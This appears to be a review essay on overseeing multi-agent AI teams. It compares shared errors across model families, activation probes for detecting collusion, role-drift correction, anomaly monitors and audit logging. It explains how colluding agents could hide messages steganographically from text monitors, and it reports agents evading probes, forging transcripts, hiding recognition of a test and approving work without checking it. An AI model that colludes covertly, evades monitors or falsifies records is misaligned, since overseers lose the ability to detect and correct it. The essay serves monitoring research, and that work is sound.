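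### When there is no right answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how similar different models' open-ended writing is. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests that allow many good answers. They then compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar content. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

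These similarity scores can make answers seem more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found that two answers to the same request score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, so some of the repetition is real. But that 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it tells us little about whether different families give similar answers.

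A simpler count does show convergence across developers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team collected a reliable set of human answers to show whether models make it more often than people do. The models may be repeating a comparison that is common in the text they all learned from. For monitoring, the result is at most indirect evidence of shared failures, because comparing time to a river is not a mistake.

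### What happens in a large population

Shared errors matter more when many organisations use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rate résumés, about 20% got none. The models' ratings were real, but the market was simulated, and some rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for every job.

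In a second simulation, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each developer, even though those models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were. This helps explain why deployers keep converging on the strongest models.

Ross and colleagues did something similar with trading. They split each agent's trade into a correction, which responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. Independent remainders cancel out as more agents join the market. If the remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is:

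(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. To measure this minimum, Ross and colleagues had seven real models respond to 64 invented market scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and adding models could not reduce it below about 0.010, roughly half the original amount.

Pairs of more capable models had more correlated remainders, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more developers does not address the main cause, but seven models are too few to support that conclusion. They list two models from each of four developers, so at most four of the 21 pairs shared a developer, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of sharing one.

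They then placed real models in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each market, many separate traders ran on the same language model, while "noise traders" bought and sold at random. When the language-model traders had accurate information, they kept the price closer to the true value, and the errors were smaller when there were more of these traders.

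The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models replaced all the noise traders, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

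The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the agents were partly following instructions. Because each market used only one model, the experiment does not show whether a mix would have done better. Ross and colleagues' equations suggest that mixing families would remove errors specific to one family, but not errors caused by information that all the agents receive. A misleading bug report could similarly mislead the company's whole team, whichever models its agents use.

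*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by economists in the US Federal Reserve system, calculates how much capital a firm would need to set aside per agent to cover recoverable financial losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. For a single agent, the firm would need $2,245. For a fleet of 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 per agent, because good outcomes for some offset bad outcomes for others. If all 256 run on one base model, their shared exposure raises the requirement to $782 per agent, about five times as much.

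No real model took part in this calculation. In the simulation, agents handle customer sessions, and a session comes under attack when the following sum falls below a threshold:

√r × F + √(1 − r) × ε

F is a factor common to the whole fleet, ε is specific to the session, and r sets how much the common factor matters. Nagaraj and Lee set r at 0.55 and chose the threshold so that 3% of all sessions come under attack. They describe all their numbers as illustrative, and the fivefold difference depends on their assumed correlation. They compared only the two extremes. A mixed fleet would presumably need between $153 and $782 per agent, depending on how correlated its families are.

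### Do these results apply to misconduct?

The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from quiz questions, while a monitor has to notice things like a backdoor in a bug fix. Two models may share a false belief about chemistry because they learned it from the same web pages, yet differ in how readily they sabotage code or overlook sabotage. Those tendencies may depend more on each developer's safety training. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both acknowledge the limits of multiple-choice tests.

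Shared errors do appear in other kinds of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, and the correlation was not distinguishably higher for pairs from the same family. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong reference answers, but removing them made little difference.

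*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Forecasts of the same event are bound to share some error because the outcome is partly unpredictable. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount on every toss, however differently they reason. These correlations are therefore weaker evidence of shared blind spots than the ones for Fermi estimates.

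*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which models judged which of two responses was better, provides the closest evidence to monitoring. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers, almost the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The 0.42 figure is also close to the rough 0.4 from the Helm data. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight models, so the company might gain more independence by adding a weaker open-weight reviewer than by adding a second leading one, though the weaker reviewer would make more mistakes.

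On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, the average correlation among the leading models was 0.41, compared with 0.44 on RewardBench. So the overlap extends beyond general knowledge and ordinary helpfulness to safety. But these judges matched the reference answers only 68% of the time on the safety data, and some of their shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human labels.

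None of these experiments had monitors from several families watch an agent hide harmful behaviour, and none measured whether agents from different families misbehave in the same situations. A direct test would have monitors from each family examine the same sabotaged and harmless work, then count how often two of them missed the same sabotage. Until a deployer has such results for its own monitors, assuming an error correlation of about 0.4 between strong models is more cautious than assuming zero.

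## The case for using only models whose internals can be read

If reviewers from different model families overlook the same things in the same text, the overseer could read the models' activations. On this view, the software company should use only models whose activations it can read, and drop Claude, GPT and Gemini even if the replacements write worse code or come from fewer developers.

Researchers who build such monitors tend to claim less than this. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, whose main experiments used teams of agents, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) present activation monitoring as a complement to reading transcripts.

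### Why text may not be enough

The argument starts from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Suppose an honest reviewer would write "looks good" half the time and "looks fine" the other half. Two colluding agents that share a list of secret random bits can use this choice to send a hidden bit. The sender scrambles the hidden bit with the next secret one, so the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and picks the phrase to match. Each phrase still appears half the time, so a monitor that reads only the text can't detect the message, but the partner can unscramble it with the same secret bit.

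The model still has to work out what to hide and how, and this may leave a trace in its activations. Experiments are needed to test whether it does and whether a probe can find the trace.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a text monitor has no access to what a model knows but does not express. Monitoring text may also become less reliable as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

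Agents can also tamper with the text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face hack. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the activations. The incident is mixed evidence for requiring readable internals, because OpenAI says its monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

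### How a probe scores an agent

To train a probe for collusion, researchers need examples of agents that collude and agents that don't. Rose and colleagues recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model. In Qwen3-32B, each layer produces 5,120 numbers per token. They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents. Scaled to length 1, these weights form a direction d. A new agent with rescaled activations z gets the score:

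s = z · d

To compute the score, the monitor multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. If a model had only two activations, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with activations of 1.5 and −0.5 would score 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This takes a few thousand multiplications per layer, far less computation than having another language model read the message.

Monitoring a team takes one more step, because the overseer wants to know whether any group of agents is colluding but doesn't know which agents belong to it. Rose and colleagues compared five ways to combine information from the agents. They did not test mixed teams, but the table shows how each method works and what it would probably require in one. The example scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

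| Method | Calculation | Requirement in a mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score: 2.1 | Scores on a common scale |
| Deception Split | Average of the top two minus average of the other two: 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 | Scores on a common scale |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier that uses the scores' variance, range and average, plus the Deception Split | Scores on a common scale |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that uses all the agents' activations, highest scorer first | Comparable activations |
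| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents | Comparable activations |

A score of 2 may be unusual from a Qwen probe but routine from a Llama probe. The company could correct for this by measuring how far each score is above the average for honest agents on the same model. Comparing activations directly is harder. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 activations per layer and gpt-oss-120b has 2,880, and even when two models have the same number, the same position may not represent the same thing in both.

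### Tests on four open-weight models

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on a set of 50 committee scenarios called Core. In one, four agents decide which of two patients should receive a liver. Two of the agents have secret instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because a hospital benefactor has asked for it. These two plan in a private channel, then all four discuss the case in public for three rounds and vote. A control run repeats the scenario with four honest agents. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which the two agents both coordinated and voted as instructed.

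They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two other sets. The first, Transfer, has 72 runs in six settings, such as a code review in which one agent submits code with a hidden vulnerability and an accomplice comments only on cosmetic issues. The second, Stego, has 20 blackjack games and 20 controls. One agent tracks the cards and signals to a partner through casual conversation, using a code the pair invented for that game. In one code, complaining about the weather meant the partner should sit out.

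The table gives the range of AUROC across the five methods.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled into a Qwen model) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

Each model's best method did well at blackjack, but the best method differed between models. On Transfer, Deception Split was best for Qwen, the Asymmetry Probe for Llama and DeepSeek, and Activation Alignment for gpt-oss. A deployer has to choose a method before knowing which will work, so the low end of each range matters too.

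In the Transfer setting closest to the company's team, a code writer plants a flaw and a test writer avoids testing it. The probes scored 0.84–0.96 in this setting when the agents ran on Llama, but 0.28–0.73 when they ran on Qwen. The best Transfer score also fell with eight Qwen agents instead of four, from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

The monitor would perform worse in use than these averages suggest. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best method for Llama caught 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer, and that false alarm rate is imprecise because there were so few honest runs.

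The blackjack games are also weaker evidence against reading text than they first appear. A Qwen judge that read the conversation caught one of the 20 colluding pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. But Claude caught 11 of the 20 when given examples from Core, the set used to train the probes, and all 20 when given examples of similar card counting, with no false alarms in either case. The agents' codes were therefore far from perfect steganography. The collusion was also detectable from the agents' actions, since the partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, compared with about zero for honest players.

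Agents in these tests colluded because their prompts told them to. To study collusion without such instructions, Rose and colleagues had two Qwen agents decide whether to approve each other's work, while a software bug stopped them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved anyway. Three of the five methods identified these rounds no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

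Every team in these experiments ran on a single model. Each of the four models in the table needed its own probe, though the training settings chosen for Qwen worked unchanged on the others. In one exploratory test, Rose and colleagues applied a Qwen probe to gpt-oss-120b by cutting the longer list of activations to fit. It scored 0.55–0.74, but only four agents showed the behaviour, so the test is weak evidence about whether probes transfer. A deployer should expect to train a new probe for each model family, and probably for each new version of a model.

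### Do the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In Core, every colluder was prompted to collude, and no honest agent was. A model's activations at the end of a message depend on everything it has processed, including its instructions, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent intended to follow it.

To keep prompts from skewing their results, Rose and colleagues varied the wording and gave all four agents identical user prompts for the final vote. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. But the colluders' system prompts still contained the instruction, which neither honest group had received, so these checks don't rule out that the probe was detecting the instruction rather than collusion.

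Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this directly by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused. Each refuser's prompt had one extra sentence saying the agent had decided not to go along. They also included agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons. Most of their agents ran on Qwen3-14B, in committees of three to eight.

They scored each committee before its vote, unlike Rose and colleagues in Core. After a vote, the outcome is part of the evidence. Without access to activations, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

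The table compares probes trained on three sets of examples.

| | Colluders and honest agents, as in Rose and colleagues | Refusers and other harmless agents added | Agents that chose freely whether to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19–45% |

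The first probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. Another published type of detector, which flags agents whose activations drift from normal, had the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman's version of this detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

A probe can identify refusers by their extra sentence, so adding them to the training data only seems to solve the problem. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the instruction and the private messages, had the model process the same public messages again, and recalculated the scores. The second probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction explains most of the result but not all of it. Unfamiliar inputs may have caused some of the drop, although the same treatment affected the third probe less.

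For the third probe, every agent received the same prompt, which let it choose whether to join, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to tell agents that joined from those that refused. It still separated them on new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, which is good evidence that activations contain information about the decision itself. But it is a weak monitor. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even its best version missed more than half of the attempts, and training it on more examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had agreed in private on something harmless.

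A probe that detects instructions can still be useful. The company knows what is in the prompts it writes for its agents, but a malicious bug report could contain an instruction that nobody noticed. The probe would need to ignore agents that read the instruction and refused to follow it, which the published version can't do.

An agent could also have a harmful goal without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned copies of Qwen on colluders' replies, so that the copies pushed the wrong option even though no prompt mentioned it. The second probe distinguished these copies from ones fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the best evidence for the view, because reading every prompt would have revealed nothing. However, the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to some trace of the colluders' replies other than the harmful goal. With its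 threshold set on earlier data, the probe also raised alarms on 21% of runs with the honest copies and 28% of runs with the original model.

Spontaneous collusion remains the hardest case. Mohsin and Rahman applied a probe to published episodes from the study that Rose and colleagues copied for their approval test. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had found agents reasoning openly about collusion in only two of their 229 cases. They used newly generated runs and had a judge look only at the agents' justifications and reflections, which may explain the difference.

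Agents that know about a probe may also try to evade it. When Mohsin and Rahman told colluding agents about the monitor and asked them to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The experiments didn't include agents trained to beat the probe, which would be a harder test.

### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic can read all of Claude's activations, so its practice is a useful guide to how much that access helps today. Its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Some of its newer tools translate activations into words. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, one of these tools showed during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model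 had recognised a test without mentioning it.

The team has also put significant effort into investigating why Claude models misbehaved, including in recent cybersecurity incidents. Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations. If the techniques still need that work, the software company would be taking a considerable risk by choosing all its agents to suit them.

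Interpretability tools are improving, and deployers of open-weight models can use some of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and they released the code with a demonstration on a Qwen model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task to earn a reward. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

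### What the company would give up

The strongest models are closed, and only their developers can read their internals. To follow this view, the company would have to replace its planner, reviewer and search agent. Probes could then cover all five agents instead of two, but the team would lose its strongest models.

Using weaker models could make sabotage easier. In Rose and colleagues' code review tests, the honest reviewers almost always found the planted vulnerability just by reading the code. A weaker reviewer might miss it, and a probe that catches 38% of attempts would not make up for that. Weaker models also make more honest mistakes, which a collusion probe isn't meant to detect.

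The company could keep some diversity by combining Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. It would need training data and a separate probe for each model, and could not use the two methods that compare activations directly. A team built entirely on Qwen would be simpler to monitor, but its agents would be more likely to share blind spots. Either way, the company would have to run every model on its own hardware or find a host that provides activations.

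Developers could instead run probes on their closed models for their customers, which Rose and colleagues list as a realistic use of their method. But each developer would see only its own model's activations, while detecting a group requires combining scores from all the agents. Each developer would have to send the company a score with every response and explain what counts as a high score, and the company would have to trust probes it can't inspect. The company could avoid this by using a surrogate model, but the activations would not be those of the agent that did the work.

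Independent evaluators could make it easier to trust a developer's monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent that went rogue. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal covers agents that developers use internally, so the software company would not yet learn from it how well anyone monitors the closed models in its own team.

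## The case for checking messages and actions, whatever the model

The software company can't read the activations of its planner, reviewer or search agent, but its own software delivers every message between the five agents and runs most of their tools. On this view, the company should use that software for oversight, checking each message, tool call and permission before it takes effect and applying the same checks to Claude as to Qwen. If it replaces Gemini with another reviewer, it needs no new probe and no help from the new model's developer. However, it will miss any misconduct that leaves no trace in text or actions.

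### Permissions and fixed formats

Some of these checks don't need a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a failure called the "confused deputy". Suppose the company's search agent, which may only read bug reports, asks the coder to delete a file, and the coder does so because it treats requests from other agents as approved. To prevent this, the company can check before every sensitive action that someone with the right authority approved it, and give each agent only the permissions its current task needs.

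The timing of the check matters. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to the $10,000 it had intended. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Fixed message formats help in a similar way. In another example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent wrongly assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the empty field for the departure airport stops the booking.

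Probably the best argument for this view is that ordinary code can carry out both checks, so they don't share the blind spots that language models from different developers have in common. But the checks can't tell whether an authorised action is a good one. The coder has permission to change the product's code, so it could pass both checks by submitting a backdoor in a correctly completed form.

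### How Agent Trajectory Control works

Free-form messages are harder to check. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) proposed Agent Trajectory Control, which tests whether each message stays within its sender's role. The aim is to prevent "role drift", in which an agent starts doing another agent's job. In one example, an executor, whose job is to carry out approved steps, says it will mark a request as approved. The message sounds reasonable, and other agents may act on it, but the executor has no authority to approve anything.

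The deployer first writes a contract for each role, listing what the role must and must not do and which kinds of statement it may make, such as asking, verifying or delegating. The deployer also supplies a role description and some example messages.

When an agent proposes a message, a separate model called an encoder turns the message and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. The encoder also turns the descriptions and examples into 16 directions per role, which together define that role's space. ATC can then measure how much of the message's vector lies in the sender's own space and how much lies in other roles' spaces.

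ATC calculates four scores and adds them using fixed weights. The last two columns give the average scores from a small pilot, in which Maliha and colleagues labelled messages as in role or drifted.

| Score | What it measures | Weight | In role | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Squared distance from the sender's own role space | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | Squared length of the part inside other roles' space | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
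| Speech acts | Confidence that the message makes kinds of statement the role may not make | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract breaches | Number of prohibited things done and required things left out | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.36 | 1.47 |

A team might have only two roles, verifying and planning, whose directions are at right angles. If a verifier's message has a length of 0.8 in the verifying direction and 0.6 in the planning direction, its deviation and leakage are both 0.6², or 0.36. The two scores correlated at 0.76 in the pilot, which Maliha and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents drift towards each other's roles. But some of that correlation comes from how the scores are defined, because any part of a message that is outside the sender's role and inside another role raises both.

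ATC then calculates a target vector z′ for a corrected message. The target has to lie in the sender's role space, and it minimises:

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first part keeps the target close to the original message z. The second penalises any overlap with other roles. Q gives the part of a vector that lies inside those roles' space, and λ is 0.5. In the example, the target keeps the 0.8 of verifying and drops the planning. The penalty is mild because a planner and a verifier, for instance, both need to reason and cite evidence. Results got worse when Maliha and colleagues banned overlap completely.

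Finally, a language model rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract. For a closed model, ATC requests the revision from the same model or another one. ATC scores the new version in the same way and adds it to the team's conversation. The executor's announcement becomes a statement that it can finish only after the verifier confirms the approval.

The published algorithm releases the rewritten message regardless of its new score. It never blocks a message or alerts a person, so it is closer to an automatic editor than to a monitor. A deployer could turn it into a monitor by adding an alarm threshold. The deployer would also need to keep the original messages, as Maliha and colleagues do in their logs, because a rewrite can hide an attempted breach from the rest of the team.

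Rewriting messages might also disrupt secret codes between agents, though Maliha and colleagues did not test this. Reid and colleagues suggest paraphrasing messages to disrupt such codes, but expect some to survive. It would be safer to have a model other than the sender do the rewriting.

### Results in mixed teams

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on three kinds of team. The first had ten agents from one model family, with roles such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor. The second had the same ten roles but used five families. The third had twelve agents from at least five families, with a policy auditor and a domain specialist added.

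The table gives results on EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows with permissions and approvals. The first figure is role consistency, the percentage of messages that an automated judge rated appropriate to the sender's role. The figure in brackets is the percentage of tasks completed. With role prompts only, agents are told their roles but are not checked. In the fixed workflow, which was the strongest alternative to ATC, agents also have to communicate in a set order.

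| Team | Role prompts only | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one family | 72.6 (61.3) | 82.6 (68.1) | 91.8 (74.6) |
| Ten agents, five families | 69.7 (60.5) | 80.4 (67.5) | 92.7 (75.8) |
| Twelve agents, five or more families | 67.4 (59.2) | 78.2 (66.8) | 93.5 (76.4) |

Without any checks, role consistency falls on all three benchmarks as the team becomes more mixed. This suggests that mixing families has a drawback missing from the case for diversity. But the evidence is weak, because only the drop from 72.6% to 69.7% comes from changing the models alone. The third team also has more agents and new roles. And the single family in the first team may have been better than average at staying in role. A fairer test would compare the mixed team with a uniform team from each of the five families.

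ATC's advantage is much larger than these differences. Task completion is the best evidence for it, because ATC is designed to keep agents in role and so should do well on role consistency. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the twelve-agent team solved 44.2% of the problems with ATC and 36.4% with the fixed workflow. Both figures are well below the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so ATC might add less to a team of leading models.

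ATC also helped when Maliha and colleagues deliberately confused the roles by asking an agent to do another agent's job. In these tests, the twelve-agent team completed 70.8% of tasks with ATC, 57.9% with the fixed workflow and 42.5% with role prompts only.

The deviation score matters most but is the hardest for a person to interpret. Leaving it out lowered role consistency from 93.5% to 80.1%, while leaving out contract breaches, which a person can read and check, lowered it only to 86.8%. A deployer therefore depends heavily on how the encoder represents each role. Rewriting messages can also do harm, as about 6% of corrections did in an audit of 100 messages in which roles legitimately overlapped.

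In the twelve-agent team, ATC took 32.4 seconds and 15.2 model calls per task, compared with 24.3 seconds and 12.4 calls for role prompts only. The number of calls is surprisingly low, because using an extra call to rewrite every message should nearly double the total. A deployer should measure the added time and calls on its own system. It could also rewrite only messages that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, ATC rewrote a quarter of the messages and still achieved 85.1% role consistency.

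For the company, the main limitation is that an agent can do harm while staying entirely in its role, as when a coder hides a backdoor in its code and a reviewer approves it. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that a message can fit its role and still be false or unsafe. They also did not test agents that were trying to get past the checks.

### Looking for unusual runs

Another approach is to look at how the whole team behaves over a task. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every tool use. From these logs it extracts numbers, such as how long an agent worked and how many tokens it used, and embeddings of the text the models wrote.

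LumiMAS trains an autoencoder on normal runs only. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, so this one reconstructs normal runs well and unusual ones badly. LumiMAS raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is above a threshold.

Solomon and colleagues compared it with a GPT-4o judge that read each agent's input and output. Half of the test runs contained a failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

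| Failure | LumiMAS: accuracy | LumiMAS: false alarms | GPT-4o judge: accuracy | GPT-4o judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 77% | 12% | 57% | 6% |
| Bias | 66% | 33% | 91% | 11% |
| Malicious user request (average of three) | 80% | 24% | 71% | 49% |
| Malicious web page | 94% | 6% | 55% | 87% |
| Poisoned database | 48% | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| Average of all seven tests | 75% | 27% | 71% | 40% |

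LumiMAS did best on the malicious web page, which lured an agent into following one link after another and so left an obvious pattern in the logs. It did no better than guessing on the poisoned database, which changes what agents write but not how they work, though a version that used only the text reached 72%. The judge was much better than LumiMAS at noticing bias. The two methods miss different things, so a deployer could gain from using both.

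LumiMAS takes less than a tenth of a second per decision, compared with several seconds for the judge. False alarms are a bigger problem for LumiMAS than speed. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that reviews each alarm, which removes about 60% of the false ones but would still leave about 11% of normal runs flagged.

LumiMAS also has to learn what is normal for each application, and in these tests it learned from more than 2,000 runs. Replacing a tool can require retraining. A new model version could probably do the same if it writes longer answers or calls tools more often, so the company would need to know when a developer changes a model. In each test, all the agents ran on the same model, either GPT-4o mini or o3-mini, so the results don't show how well LumiMAS works for a team that mixes models.

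Some monitors that work from outside the model still depend on what a developer's API returns. A check is independent of the developer only if it needs nothing beyond text and actions. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) had agents work together to identify a culprit among several suspects. Their monitor measured how uncertain an agent was when it named a suspect, and restarted the game if failure seemed likely. In a two-agent version, this raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. But the monitor needs log-probabilities. For GPT-4o, it used those of the ten most likely tokens, which is impossible with Claude or the newer Gemini models.

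### Who sees the whole team?

The main objection to this view is that nobody may be able to check the whole team. A developer's safeguards cover only calls to its own models, so in cases of deliberate misuse each developer can be left with only part of the evidence. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI banned accounts whose users had refined phishing software with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could see the preparation but not what happened on DeepSeek. It also confirmed that a group it had disrupted earlier was the one Anthropic had just described in a threat report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes attackers who use different models at different stages of their work.

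In those cases, people split the work between models to attack someone else, and a mixed team splits its work the same way by design. Suppose the search agent finds a password in an old bug report, the coder copies it into a test file and the tester uploads that file to a public server. OpenAI sees a routine search, the company's code scanner checks a new test and its network monitor records an ordinary upload. Only someone who can follow the password through all three steps will notice the leak.

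*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which three monitoring systems each miss a pattern that is visible only in their combined data. Human approval can fail for the same reason. A person may approve one agent's general plan without seeing that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database.

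The deployer can solve much of this problem because only it can record every agent's messages and actions. It has to combine those records, though, and it can't do this alone when its agents work with a supplier's or customer's agents. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation cryptographically sign its own agents' records and add them to a shared log. A signature shows that the organisation stands by its record and that nobody has altered it since signing, but not that the record is true.

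Even with a complete log, reviewers may not find a single culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm sometimes comes from many individually reasonable steps, with no decisive mistake among them.

### What a common log needs

To reconstruct a failure, the company needs a log of which agent acted, which exact model version it ran on, who asked it to act and what it received. Software that the agents can't change should write this log, since agents forged parts of some transcripts in the Hugging Face hack.

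OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, has drafted common fields for AI agents. Each record, called a span, can point to the span that started it, which shows what called what. The table lists the most relevant fields in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Separates two agents that run on the same model | Required where applicable |
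| Agent version | Shows when the deployer changed the agent | Required when available |
| Requested model | Records what the deployer asked for | Required if available |
| Response model | Records which model answered | Recommended |
| Provider name | Records who supplied the model | Required, but may be wrong |
| Input messages | Records what the agent received | Optional |

The deployer of a mixed team may request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. If the name of the responding model changes, the deployer knows to retest its monitors. But OpenTelemetry's conventions only recommend recording that name, and they make recording the messages optional, so a product can follow the conventions and still leave out information that an investigator needs.

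The log may also list OpenAI as the provider when another developer's model answered, because many services use OpenAI's request format to offer other developers' models. If a developer updates a model or sends some requests to a different one under the same name without reporting it, the log fields stay the same. The company could look for such changes by sending each model a fixed set of test messages every day and comparing the answers.

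These conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, says OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a concept paper the same month, NIST (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their permissions and audit their actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

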